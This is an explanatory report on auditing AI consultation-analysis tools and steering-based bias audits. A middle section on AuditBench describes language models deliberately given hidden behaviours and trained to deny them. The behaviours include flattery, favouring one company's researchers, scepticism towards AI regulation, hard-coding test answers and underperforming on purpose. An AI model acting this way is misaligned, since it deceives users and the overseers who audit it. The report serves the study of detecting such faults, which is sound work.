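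The most useful record would probably be the theme assigned to each answer. An auditor could match these labels to the published answers and see within minutes how the distrustful group's answers were classified. If most were under "calls for regulation", the likely cause would be the sorting or the list of themes. If they had their own theme but it never reached the report, the auditor would check the drafts next. Since the answers are already public, releasing the labels would add little privacy risk.

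An auditor may not be able to tell from the records whether a poor draft came from a bad prompt or a weak model, because either can produce the same draft. The auditor would have to run the same answers with a different prompt, then with a different model. This test requires the original prompts and black-box access to the models, but not the models' weights. All four models were commercial products, so outsiders could attempt the test if the department released its prompts and the providers still offered the same versions. The British government has already published code and evaluations for some of its own consultation tools.

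## British government consultation tools: open code and published evaluations

British officials use two AI tools to analyse consultations and have published far more about both than Canada has about its pipeline. The Incubator for AI, a technical team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built Consult. The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, built the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT).

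Both tools find themes in people's written answers, then label each answer with the themes it mentions. An auditor can always compare a label with the text of the answer, because neither tool predicts how anyone would rate a new statement.

### How the tools find and assign themes

DSIT's *Consult*, published in May 2025, is a transparency record, a standard form on which British public bodies describe the algorithms they use. Together with the Incubator's evaluations, it shows how an answer passes through Consult:

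1. A language model adds background to the consultation question.
2. It marks each answer as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal.
3. It extracts themes from batches of answers, using those marks to form the batches.
4. It merges the themes from all the batches into a shorter list.
5. It rewords any theme that expresses a position, so that the list is neutral.
6. Officials edit the list and approve it.
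7. The model assigns themes to each answer and gives a reason for its choice.

The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes a similar process with more repetition. Language models process the same answers several times in different random orders, and a further step merges the themes they find into one list. The CAT also lists "golden insights", rare themes that may matter for policy. Officials read a random sample of answers and correct both lists. Several models then check each answer for each theme, and the CAT assigns a theme only if a majority of them find it.

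| | Consult | CAT |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | OpenAI's GPT-4o, on Microsoft's Azure service | Google's Gemini models |
| Code and prompt templates | Public | Described, but not printed or linked in the evaluation |
| Transparency record | Published in May 2025 | Drafted but unpublished in December 2025 |
| Officials review the themes | Yes | Yes |
| Officials review the labels | Yes, in the evaluations | Optional |

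The Department for Transport had analysed about 200,000 responses with the CAT by December 2025. Consult is at an earlier stage. In September 2026 the Incubator for AI's *Consult* page listed the tool as closed to new consultations, with a wider roll-out planned for 2027.

### What an F1 score measures

Both teams judge the labels by F1 score. Suppose the blind participant in the chatbot consultation writes that pop-ups interrupt her screen reader, annoy everyone and do nothing for children. An official labels her answer with accessibility, annoyance and child safety, but the tool omits the accessibility label.

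Precision is the share of the tool's labels that the official also chose, here 2 out of 2. Recall is the share of the official's labels that the tool found, here 2 out of 3. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.67 ÷ 1.67 = 0.8

A score of 1 means the labels are identical. The teams calculate F1 for each answer and report the average. In this example, the tool gets a fairly good score of 0.8 even though it misses the accessibility objection.

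### Consult's results

*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the tool on a Scottish Government consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six officials split the answers between them and corrected Consult's labels. They left 60% of answers unchanged, and the average F1 was 0.76. Two human reviewers in an earlier evaluation scored slightly higher against each other, at 0.81, but on different material.

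Consult's next result, on the Independent Water Commission's call for views, was better. DSIT's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against two groups of reviewers, who scored 0.74 against each other.

The government also presented this result in a more flattering way. According to MLex's *UK govt AI tool accelerated decision to abolish water regulator* (2025), Consult agreed with one or both groups 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. But matching either of two groups is easier than matching one particular group. A third human group that agreed with each of the others 55% of the time could match at least one of them up to 77.5% of the time, so Consult's lead over such a group could be as small as 5.5 points, rather than 28.

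The largest test, reported in the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), had 125 people review 87,738 answers to a consultation on health and disability benefits. Pairs of reviewers first checked 17,000 answers and scored 0.710 against each other. Policy experts then gave more feedback on the themes, and single reviewers checked the other 70,738 answers. Consult scored 0.816 against these single reviewers. Clearer themes in the second phase could explain part of Consult's higher score.

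On answers from an organised campaign, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against the reviewers in the first phase, while the reviewers scored about 0.48 against each other. In the second phase, Consult scored about 0.86 on the same three questions. The Incubator calls these results encouraging but doesn't explain why the score nearly doubled. An auditor would want to see both versions of the theme list and the instructions reviewers received in each phase.

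### Reviewers who see the AI's answer first

In the Scottish and benefits evaluations, reviewers saw answers with Consult's themes already ticked and decided whether to change them. People tend to stay close to a suggestion they have seen, which psychologists call anchoring. An official who is unsure whether an answer is about "safety" or "training" may leave Consult's tick in place, and the evaluation will then count the theme as correct.

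The Scottish officials spent a median of 23 seconds on each answer. Answers that took them 20 to 30 seconds averaged 48 words, which take about 12 seconds to read at an ordinary pace. That left them about 12 seconds to check a list of 10 to 18 themes. They made many corrections, adding 1,671 labels and removing 763, so they weren't just approving whatever they saw. But we can't tell from these figures how many labels they would have chosen differently on a blank form.

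According to DSIT's record of an early test of Consult, two policy advisers each labelled 200 answers to three questions, and a senior adviser supplied the correct labels. Consult matched the senior adviser's themes 62% of the time, and the two advisers matched them 70 to 73% of the time. The test was small and gave no credit for partial matches, but it is the least favourable comparison with people, and the only one for Consult in which people clearly did their own labelling.

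The Department for Transport ran blind and non-blind tests of the CAT. People analysed the answers without seeing the CAT's output in the blind tests, while officials corrected that output in the non-blind ones.

| | Blind | Non-blind |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the human list of themes that the CAT found | 75% of 165 | 90% of 480 |
| Share of the CAT's themes that matched the human list | 50% | 91% |
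| F1 for labels | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Answers in the label test | 9,098 | 720 |

Anchoring probably accounts for some of the gap, and the department acknowledges the risk. But the two tests used different questions and reviewers, and the department upgraded the models between some of them. Another language model was also used to match themes in the blind test, and it makes mistakes (its F1 against human judgments was 0.8). The 50% figure is low partly because real themes that the human analysts had overlooked counted against the CAT.

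The department also tested whether the CAT agreed with people as much as people agreed with each other, using kappa, a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. On eight questions labelled by paid online workers, the CAT agreed with the workers slightly more than they agreed with each other. On a question about transport strategy that two government researchers labelled from scratch, kappa was 0.77 between the researchers but 0.60 between the CAT and the researchers. In a survey of Kharkiv residents, where researchers corrected the CAT's labels, kappa was 0.92 between the CAT and the researchers and 0.75 between the researchers themselves. The last two comparisons use only 50 answers each, but their results are consistent with anchoring.

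An auditor could measure the effect by giving the same answers to two randomly chosen groups of officials, showing the AI's ticks to only one group, and comparing the two groups' labels. This requires only stored output and some staff time, not access to the model.

#### Who ran the tests, and who could repeat them

The teams that built the tools also designed and published the evaluations. Officials from other departments did much of the reviewing for Consult, which adds some independence, but the developers chose the measures and baselines. To their credit, both teams published unfavourable results about their tools.

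An outsider can run Consult's public code on new text, but to reproduce the 0.76 they would also need the answers, the approved themes, the exact settings and every reviewer's labels. The Scottish evaluation replaces the theme names with letters, so readers cannot tell what "theme B" was, though it accounted for nearly a third of the labels officials added on one question. Repeating the CAT's tests would be harder, because an outsider would also need its prompts and code.

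### How an average hides a rare theme

Suppose 20 of the 2,000 people in the chatbot consultation mention screen readers, and each also makes one other point. A tool never assigns the accessibility theme but labels everything else correctly. Those 20 answers each get an F1 score of 0.67 and the other 1,980 each get 1, so the average is a nearly perfect 0.997 despite the missing theme.

The Incubator also checks whether themes keep their rank, because policymakers care more about which themes are most common than about exact counts. In the benefits consultation, themes moved by half a place on average. But that check left out any theme assigned to fewer than 5% of answers, and the screen-reader theme was assigned to only 1%. An auditor who cares about small groups should ask for each theme's recall.

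A theme can also be left off the list before labelling starts. Reviewers of the Scottish consultation used the label "Other" 793 times for points that the theme list didn't cover, while Consult used it 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No reason given". So Consult had sometimes recorded a person as giving no reason when the reason wasn't on the list.

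The officials later found that Consult's original long list had covered most of these points. The themes were lost when the model shortened the list and officials edited it. Reviewers had used some of the "Other" labels by mistake or for general negativity. For the rest, the long list shows at which stage the theme was lost. Someone with only the final labels would probably have blamed the labelling.

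Officials who read only a sample of answers can also miss rare themes. The Department for Transport uses a calculator to suggest how many answers they should read. In its example, officials who read 120 of 5,000 answers can be 95% confident of seeing all 15 main themes, assuming each appears in at least 5% of answers. A theme that appears in 1% of answers has about a 30% chance of not appearing in that sample.

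The CAT's golden insights are a sensible response, but the evaluation provides little evidence of how many the tool misses. On driving-test bookings, with about 25,600 answers per question, its measured recall for golden insights was 100% because officials added practically none to its list. But they had read only a sample of the answers, so they were unlikely to notice a missing one. The same 100% is more convincing for a call for evidence about ports, where each question drew about 34 answers and the team read them all.

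### Accuracy across groups of people

To look for bias, the Department for Transport used answers from about 1,200 people it had recruited online, who reported their age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender and main language. It then tested whether any of these predicted the F1 score of a person's answers. None made much difference. The largest gaps were about three percentage points, in favour of Asian and mixed-ethnicity participants. (Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* wrongly reports that the CAT was systematically less accurate for some groups.)

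For people whose main language isn't English, the estimate was one point lower, with a margin of error of about four points either way, so the loss could be as large as five points. The sample had only 11 people aged 70 or over and seven without formal qualifications, too few to analyse. The check treated 226 disabled people as one group, so it can't show whether the CAT works for people who use screen readers. Paid online survey participants may also write more fluently than many people who answer consultations. The check covered labelling but not the search for themes.

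Consult's check was larger. In the benefits consultation, its F1 was 0.819 for answers from disabled people and 0.815 for those from non-disabled people. Reviewers chose "None of the above" for 4.4% of answers from each group, so the theme list seems to have covered both equally well. But the much narrower margin of error for disabled people suggests that they wrote most of the answers, as one would expect on this subject. Consult may still miss their concerns in a consultation where they are a small minority, such as 20 people in 2,000. Reviewers also started from Consult's ticks, so anchoring could have hidden a difference between the groups.

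### What the public wants officials to check

*How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* reports on 18 discussion sessions that Nesta, a research foundation, held with 144 people in May and June 2025. After learning how Consult works, 60% of participants felt positive about its use and 18% felt negative. When asked to pick up to three safeguards, 85% chose human oversight, the most popular choice, and more than half chose clear records. Participants thought officials should check more answers when a topic is sensitive or local.

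Nesta worked on the study with the Incubator, which reviewed the explanatory videos for accuracy and balance. Only 42% of participants were comfortable with the level of risk, and more than three-quarters were still worried that someone could manipulate the model, even after hearing what the Incubator planned to do about it.

The Scottish reviewers said they would prefer not to read every answer, but they didn't yet trust the tool without human checks. The Department for Transport makes the review of labels optional because it thinks officials' time is better spent on the themes. An optional review is reasonable for common themes, but the evidence for skipping it comes partly from the non-blind scores, which anchoring may have raised.

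### What prompts and code let an auditor trace

An auditor who reads Consult's published design can find a problem that they might not think to look for with queries. The tool rewords themes to remove any position and records separately whether each person agrees with the proposal. In the chatbot consultation, the office worker opposes the thirty-minute reminder because it goes too far, and another participant opposes it because he wants a complete ban on chatbots. Consult could mark both as "disagree" and give both the theme "level of regulation", and a chart would then count them as one group despite their opposite demands.

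This rewording is one way a pipeline could soften outright opposition, as critics suspected in Canada. An auditor who has read the design can check for it straight away by comparing the themes before and after.

Knowing the CAT's voting rule is useful in the same way. Suppose three models vote, and each has an independent 80% chance of detecting a clearly stated theme. The majority will detect it 90% of the time. If each has only a 30% chance of detecting an oddly worded point, the majority will detect it just 22% of the time. Majority voting therefore misses fewer clear points than a single model would, but more oddly worded ones. An auditor with the individual votes could find the answers where one model detected a theme but was outvoted.

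The documentation also explains that the CAT's margins of error don't account for wrong labels, because the department calculates them by resampling the labelled answers. If 10% of 2,000 people raise a theme and the tool finds only half of them, the chart will show 5% with a range of about 4 to 6%, well below the true figure.

Both tools also produce written reasons for some of their choices. These reasons can help an auditor decide where to look, but the stored lists, votes and edits are more reliable evidence.

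To audit a particular consultation, an auditor needs more than the public code. ThemeFinder, Consult's theme-finding package, lets each user choose a model and write an instruction describing the consultation, as shown in the example on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The auditor needs the instruction the department wrote. The Department for Transport found that even minor changes to its prompts affected the CAT's results. The auditor also needs to know which version the department used, because piwheels' archive page *themefinder* (2025) lists four releases between 14 and 20 February 2025 alone.

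### What stays closed when a company hosts the model

Both departments rent their models, so neither can give an auditor the weights or activations. GPT-4o runs on Microsoft's servers, and Google says the CAT uses its Vertex AI platform. In its record, DSIT lists the model's opacity as a risk and relies on officials' judgment to manage it.

The Department for Transport tried a form of grey-box access, using the probabilities of the model's output words to look for doubtful labels. The model put nearly all its probability on one answer for every label tested, including those that reviewers judged wrong. Grey-box access was essential to the slate-building method in "Generative Social Choice", but it would have added little here. The department suggests using disagreement between the voting models to find doubtful labels, which an auditor could do with stored votes.

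The identity of a hosted model can be unclear. DSIT's record lists the "model version" as 2024-02-01, which is a version of Azure's interface. That date is earlier than GPT-4o's release, so it can't identify which version of GPT-4o produced the results. An auditor would need that version of GPT-4o to rerun the test, and proof that the department had used it.

The Incubator says it can switch Consult to another model. An auditor could therefore run the public code with a model whose weights anyone can download, and examine that model's internals. This might show that a prompt causes similar problems in different models. But the substitute model, like a substitute for DeepMind's reward model, couldn't explain the original model's mistakes.

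## AuditBench: finding a hidden slant with queries and with internals

Outsiders could not inspect the internals of GPT-4o, the Habermas Machine or the models behind the Canadian and British consultation tools, so those cases can't show how much such access would have helped. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AuditBench* by planting a known behaviour in each of 56 other language models and giving an automated investigator different tools for finding it.

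None of these models predicted stakeholders' preferences or summarised a consultation. But one of the planted behaviours was scepticism towards AI regulation, which is close to what an auditor might fear in a model that summarises public views on AI rules.

### How the experiment worked

All 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. The researchers chose 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation. Others need a particular trigger. For example, one behaviour is giving only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at the AI company Anthropic.

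The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by fine-tuning on example conversations that display it or on invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting and two levels of concealment gave 56 models.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It was told that each model had a planted behaviour but not which one. It could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had an extra tool. At the end of a run it submitted up to ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers ran every set-up 16 times on every model, or 896 runs per set-up.

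Allowing ten guesses makes success much easier than in a real audit. An investigator that is right once and wrong nine times counts as fully successful, but a ministry could do little with a list of ten suspected slants until someone had tested each one. Every model also had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none.

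### The tools

Three of the query-based tools changed how the investigator prompted the model. The investigator could write the start of the model's answer and let the model continue (prefilling), have the model write what a user might say, or have it continue a text outside any conversation. Each tool had a basic version, in which the investigator wrote every prompt itself, and a "scaffolded" version, in which a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts, guided by a hint if the investigator gave one. The scaffolded version returned all the answers together.

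A further query-based tool, Petri, gave the investigator records of automated conversations with the model. The other five tools used the model's internals, and two of these matter most here:

- A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's activations down into "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has a label, so the auditor sees a list of topics, such as "AI governance", instead of thousands of unexplained numbers.
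- An activation oracle is a copy of the original language model with extra training in answering questions about activations, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) explains. The auditor feeds it activations from the model under audit and gets a description in ordinary words. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), oracles could often recover a secret word that a model had learned not to say.

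The remaining internal tools were the logit lens, which shows the words a model rates most likely partway through its computation, and two steering methods, which alter activations to change the model's answers.

### Queries did better overall

With ordinary chat alone, the investigator found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs. With the three scaffolded query tools it succeeded in 51.6% to 58.0%, and no internal tool did as well. How much the internal tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the models:

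| How the researchers planted the behaviour | Concealment training | Average effect of the internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Invented documents | Weaker | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Example conversations | Weaker | Almost no change |
| Invented documents | Stronger | Success fell by 3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Stronger | Success fell by 3.8 points |

The four sets are the same size, so the gains and losses roughly cancel out.

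The models in the last row were the hardest to audit. The tools succeeded 22.2% of the time on average, against 51.3% for the easiest set. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat, and the best tool beat it by only 2.1 percentage points, or fewer than five extra successes in 224 runs. The query tools therefore lost almost all of their advantage too.

Developers who fine-tune a model for public input are more likely to use examples of the task than documents about the model. DeepMind, for example, trained the Habermas Machine on people's rankings. The two sets with example conversations are therefore probably the better guide, although a summariser with an accidental slant would not have been trained to hide it.

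Asking a model about its slant is a poor test even before the model has been trained to conceal it. In Sheshadri and colleagues' summary of the work, models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations admitted to it on only about 9% of test prompts before concealment training, compared with about 51% for models that had learned it from documents.

### The planted scepticism towards AI regulation

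The models with this behaviour express doubts about AI rules when a conversation turns to specific legislation. On the version that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, the results were:

| What the investigator had besides chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 of 16 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 8 of 16 |
| Activation oracle | 14 of 16 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 15 of 16 |
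| Scaffolded text completion | 15 of 16 |

The difference between 14 and 15 is not meaningful, but the sparse autoencoder's improvement on chat is too large to be due to chance. So internal access helped here, although a richer kind of query helped at least as much.

This model wasn't a fair test, however, because it was one of the 12 models, out of 56, that the researchers had used to choose settings for their tools. All 16 runs were also on this one model, so they show how reliably the investigator could solve this case, not how often it would find a similar slant in another model.

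The sparse autoencoder supplied a topic by returning features about AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. The investigator then asked the model about policy until it found that the model was sceptical about regulating AI in particular. In an example from *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an earlier Anthropic investigator also started with a model's internals, which led it to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often. It then checked by questioning the model.

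A clue about the topic is less useful to someone auditing a consultation. If the ministry is asking whether chatbots must show reminders, an auditor will suspect a slant on AI rules before using any tool. The auditor could test that suspicion with queries alone, by giving the model mirror-image sets of submissions. Internal tools would be more useful for finding a slant nobody had thought of, such as a tendency to play down costs to small firms.

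The trigger can also be a person's identity. For the model that praised Anthropic researchers, none of the internal tools helped. The scaffolded tool that has the model write a user's messages found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. It worked because the model kept writing messages as users who worked at Anthropic. A summariser might similarly give more weight to submissions from one company's staff. An auditor could test for this by submitting the same paragraph under several employers' names, but would first need a reason to suspect it.

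### Whether this counts against deeper access

Casper and colleagues argue that white-box access allows more rigorous audits, but the AuditBench results suggest that it doesn't guarantee them. The investigators with internal tools could do everything the chat-only investigator could, yet they did worse on average on half the models. More access doesn't help if it leads the auditor to spend time on the wrong things.

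But the experiment compared tools, not levels of access as Casper and colleagues define them. An auditor with the weights can also use every query tool, while AuditBench gave each investigator one extra tool at a time. The experiment therefore can't show whether a sparse autoencoder and scaffolded prefilling together would beat scaffolded prefilling alone, which is the more useful comparison for an auditor deciding what access to request.

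#### The investigator used its tools badly

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without improving the investigator's success, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. In one case, the model's planted fault was cheating on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder pointed to the input and output format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the fault.

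Internal tools could also mislead the investigator. When the researchers steered a model towards honesty, it often confessed to faults it didn't have, and the investigator pursued them. On the easiest set, the investigator scored 11 points lower with this tool than with plain chat.

A better investigator might therefore get more from the internals, but the one tested also had trouble with query tools. It never used the basic text-completion tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. The basic version found behaviours in only about 15% of runs where the scaffolded version found them reliably.

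The internal tools were also handicapped because the sparse autoencoder, the oracle and the logit lens always reported on the same 50 general prompts. The investigator couldn't point them at a topic, but it could give the scaffolded query tools a hint and run them again. An auditor of the chatbot consultation would want to run a sparse autoencoder on the actual submissions, which might work better than questions about a model's secret goals, but AuditBench doesn't test this.

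#### A later internal tool did better

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned from fine-tuning. An auditor needs the model's weights to attach it. The AuditBench investigator succeeded in 59% of runs with this tool, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best earlier tool that used the model's internals.

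That lead is uncertain because the comparison used AuditBench's earlier figures. Sheshadri and colleagues later found an error in their training data that made some models write the user's next message into their own answers. After they retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments, the best query tool scored 58.0%. The adapter would need to be tested on the corrected models to see whether it is still ahead.

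The adapter also makes many false reports. Shenoy and colleagues tried it on two models trained to underperform on purpose, and 33.0% of its answers mentioned that kind of fault. But 15.8% of its answers about AuditBench models, which don't have the fault, mentioned it too. If one model in ten had the fault, a single such answer would raise an auditor's estimate of the chance that a model has it from 10% to only about 19%.

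The adapter in the AuditBench test was also expensive to build, because it required almost 600 specially fine-tuned models. Once built, it is cheap to use on other models fine-tuned from the same original model, but it is less useful if the slant was already in the original. That is the more likely problem when a department rents a general-purpose model, as both British teams did. In a test of two behaviours, adapters reported them in 22% and 26% of answers when the researchers had planted them afterwards, but in only 8% and 10% when the original model already had them.

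This kind of tool is still improving. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) trained a similar add-on partly on blends of fine-tuned models, which raised its rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points. That result can't be compared with the 58.0% because it measures the add-on's own answers, not an investigator's success.

#### The researchers planted the slants

Narrow fine-tuning may leave unusually clear traces. *Diff Mining* (2026) reports an argument that models trained this way are unrealistically easy to detect and so make poor tests of auditing methods. Sheshadri and colleagues list the same concern among their limitations. A real slant might instead come from thousands of slightly one-sided judgments by the developer's raters, with no single topic standing out in the activations.

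Other work on the same models supports this worry. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a method that compares a fine-tuned model's weights with the original's. The method worked much better than earlier ones on models that had learned from documents, but hardly helped on those that had learned from example conversations. Some of the success of internal tools may therefore be due to how the researchers planted the behaviour.

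The planting helped the query tools too. Text completion worked especially well on models that had learned from documents, probably because continuing a document resembles their training. All of AuditBench's success rates could overstate how often the tools would find a slant that nobody planted, and the experiment can't show which kind of tool's success rate would fall more.

### What "black-box" means in these results

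The three best tools count as black-box because they only send text to the model and read the text it returns, but each needs more control over the input than many commercial services allow. The plain-chat version, which Sheshadri and colleagues compare to what most services offer, succeeded in 35.5% of runs. An auditor who can reach a consultation tool's model only through an ordinary commercial interface should therefore expect a success rate closer to 35.5% than to 58.0%.

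*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* uses the label "black-box" even more loosely, applying it to a method that needs the model's scores for possible next words. Casper and colleagues would class this as grey-box access.

The difference matters when an auditor negotiates access. Letting an auditor write the start of the model's answer, or have it continue plain text, discloses far less about the model than sharing its weights, and in this experiment it helped more than any of the original internal tools. It would not help with the Habermas Machine's reward model, which returns only a score instead of text. An auditor would have to vary the opinions and statements given to that model and compare the scores.

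It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the special access and how much from sending many varied prompts. Prefilling without scaffolding was no better than chat. The study did not test scaffolded chat, in which a second model would write a hundred ordinary questions. Petri came closest and performed about as well as plain chat overall, but most of its standard scenarios concern sabotage and fit the planted behaviours poorly. If a hundred well-chosen ordinary questions worked as well as the scaffolded tools, an auditor could run them through a standard commercial service without special permission.

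## What activations add, and how internal evidence can mislead

The investigators in AuditBench had to discover an unknown behaviour. An auditor who already suspects that a model relies on something specific, such as a person's race, can use the model's activations to measure that reliance. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) do this by changing the activations and recording how the model's decision changes. They tested language models on simulated decisions about defendants, borrowers, university applicants and patients. An auditor of a preference predictor could use the same method, but the paper's results come from other tasks.

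### How a steering audit works

A steering vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a concept. To find one for gender, the researchers ran each model on sentences containing gender stereotypes. They used the model's own output probabilities to score how strongly it associated each sentence with women or men. They then subtracted the average activations for neutral sentences and averaged the results, weighted by these scores, to get the direction. For race, they used sentences in African American English and in the English that white Americans commonly speak.

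The audit takes each test case through four steps:

1. The auditor removes open mentions of the concept, for example by setting a loan applicant's gender to "unknown".
2. The auditor runs the model up to a chosen layer and removes whatever part of the activations already lies along the direction. This puts every case at the same neutral point.
3. The auditor moves the activations along the direction by a set amount, λ. The researchers used 11 settings from −1 (towards "white" or "male") to 1 (towards "Black" or "female").
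4. The model finishes its computation, and the auditor records the output at each setting.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 replace the activations h with

h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv

Here v̂ is the direction with length 1, ρ is how far h already lies along it from the neutral reference, and v is the same direction scaled to suit the model. The sensitivity of the output f to a concept C, for an input x, is

S_C(x) = ∇f(h) · v

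Multiplying the gradient ∇f(h) by v gives the change in output per unit of movement along the concept. In practice, the researchers plot the outputs against λ, fit a straight line and use its slope as the average sensitivity. If a predictor's average rating for a draft about pop-ups falls from 4.0 at λ = −1 to 3.5 at 0 and 3.0 at 1, its sensitivity is −0.5 rating points per unit of λ.

A model meets an invariance requirement if the size of its score is at most a threshold, ε, and a dependence requirement if it is at least ε. Using a straight line can hide dependence on the concept, because the slope is zero if moving in either direction from the neutral point lowers the rating by the same amount. Auditors should therefore look at the plotted outputs as well as the score.

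### A small gap in outcomes and a large sensitivity

In the simulated trials, the only evidence was a transcript of something the defendant had said. The researchers used 500 pairs of sentences, each with one version in either dialect, and asked the models for a verdict. Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, gave the most striking result:

| How the researchers varied race | Effect on Saul-7B's conviction rate |
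|---|---|
| The defendant's dialect, in the prompt | 2.9 points higher for African American English |
| The defendant's race, named in the prompt | 14.7 points lower for Black defendants |
| Steering, with a direction from dialect sentences | Rises 19.7 points per unit of λ towards "Black" |
| Steering, with a direction from texts about racial identity | Rises 4.6 points per unit of λ towards "Black" |

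Cyberey and colleagues contrast a gap of about 2.5% under queries with a sensitivity of 20% under steering, and conclude that steering can reveal dependence on race that queries miss. The two numbers measure different things, so the steering result doesn't mean that the true gap is 20 points.

The gap from queries is the difference in average outcomes between two sets of real sentences. The sensitivity is a rate of change, so its size depends on the unit. The researchers scaled λ so that a setting of 1 corresponds roughly to a text the model would assign to one group with complete confidence. Most sentences give a much weaker signal. If the two sets were only 0.15 units apart on average, a sensitivity of 20 points per unit would produce a gap of 3 points, and both measurements would be correct.

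When the gap is low but the sensitivity is high, defendants whose speech gives the model a stronger racial signal than the test inputs did might face a larger gap. But an auditor can't work out from the sensitivity how many such defendants there are, or what would happen to any of them. The gap is the better estimate of harm to people like those in the test set.

Naming the defendant as Black in the prompt lowered the conviction rate for all four models in this task, by 6 to 15 points, while steering towards "Black" raised it for all four. To explain this, the researchers suggest that models sometimes associate a sentence with a different group from the one on its label. Another possibility is that developers have trained these models to be careful when a prompt mentions race, and that steering bypasses this training. In either case, a court that used such a model would need to know both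 results, because real case files sometimes state a defendant's race and sometimes only hint at it.

### How well the scores hold up

As one of three checks on their scores, the researchers built a second set of steering vectors from different texts. In the trial task, the two vectors never gave scores with opposite signs for the same model, whereas the two kinds of query often did. This shows that the method is fairly consistent, but it could still be measuring the wrong thing. The dialect vector, for example, may have captured informal speech as well as race. The second vector also cut Saul-7B's score from 19.7 to 4.6, which the researchers attribute to the vectors' different layers and scales.

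The next check used names. In the credit task, each model judged 1,000 loan applicants, and the score is the difference in the predicted chance of bad credit for women compared with men. The researchers inserted first names in place of a stated gender, then narrowed the list to names that US parents give almost entirely to one sex. The figures are in percentage points, or points per unit of λ for steering:

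| Model | Gender stated | Names about 90% or more one sex | Names only one sex has | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.7 | −1.3 | −4.3 | −5.1 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.2 | −1.0 | −2.9 | −2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.3 | −1.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | +1.1 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −3.7 |

For Llama, the most strongly gendered names produced a gap close to the steering score, which suggests that steering had revealed a dependence that ordinary inputs can trigger. But the gap shrank to 1.3 points when the list included names that were only 90% one sex. Names that belong entirely to one sex may also be rarer, or more common in some ethnic groups, so gender may not explain the whole difference. The best evidence for the steering result came from queries that anyone with black-box access could have sent if they had thought of them.

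The last check tested whether steering had affected anything besides gender. A first-order Sobol' index is the share of the variation in a model's output that one input, such as credit history, accounts for by itself. Steering changed the indices of the five most important inputs by at most 0.01, while adding names changed them by up to 0.07. The result is reassuring about the inputs the researchers listed, but the check can't detect changes in anything they left out, such as how formal an applicant sounds.

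The name check covered only the credit task, and the Sobol' check covered credit and university admissions. Neither covered the trials, which produced the 20% figure. In admissions and medicine, both steering and queries mostly showed little bias, so the method doesn't show large effects everywhere.

#### Why a score can be too high or too low

Steering can produce activations that no real input would. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) warns that experiments of this kind may show how to control a network without showing how it reasons. One reason is what *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls hidden pathways, parts of a network that stay inactive on natural inputs but affect the output once someone alters the activations. A predictor could have a high sensitivity to blindness because of a pathway that no participant's paragraph would activate.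 *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes a possible remedy, steering along the curved surface where natural activations lie instead of in a straight line.

A low sensitivity score can also be wrong, so an auditor can't clear a model on that score alone. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) explains that a model may represent a concept in a form that no single direction captures. The ordinary method of building a steering vector then fails, even though the model has the concept and may be using it. Cyberey and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes concepts correspond to linear directions.

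Auditors can check a vector before trusting it. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 behaviours in one language model and found that steering was more reliable when the pairs of examples used to build a vector all pointed in a similar direction. If the examples for "blindness" pointed in many different directions, their average would be a poor basis for an audit.

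### Deciding what a preference predictor may use

Cyberey and colleagues assume that gender and race should make no difference to a verdict or a loan decision. No such simple rule works for predicting opinions, because blind and sighted people may want different things.

Some participants in the chatbot consultation wrote paragraphs that reveal whether they are blind but don't mention pop-ups. Among them, 60% of the sighted people and 20% of the blind people would approve the draft being tested, "Show reminders in a pop-up that users can close". If the predictor ignores blindness and predicts approval for everyone, it is correct for 60% of the sighted people and 20% of the blind people. If it uses blindness and predicts disapproval for every blind person, it is correct for 80% of them.

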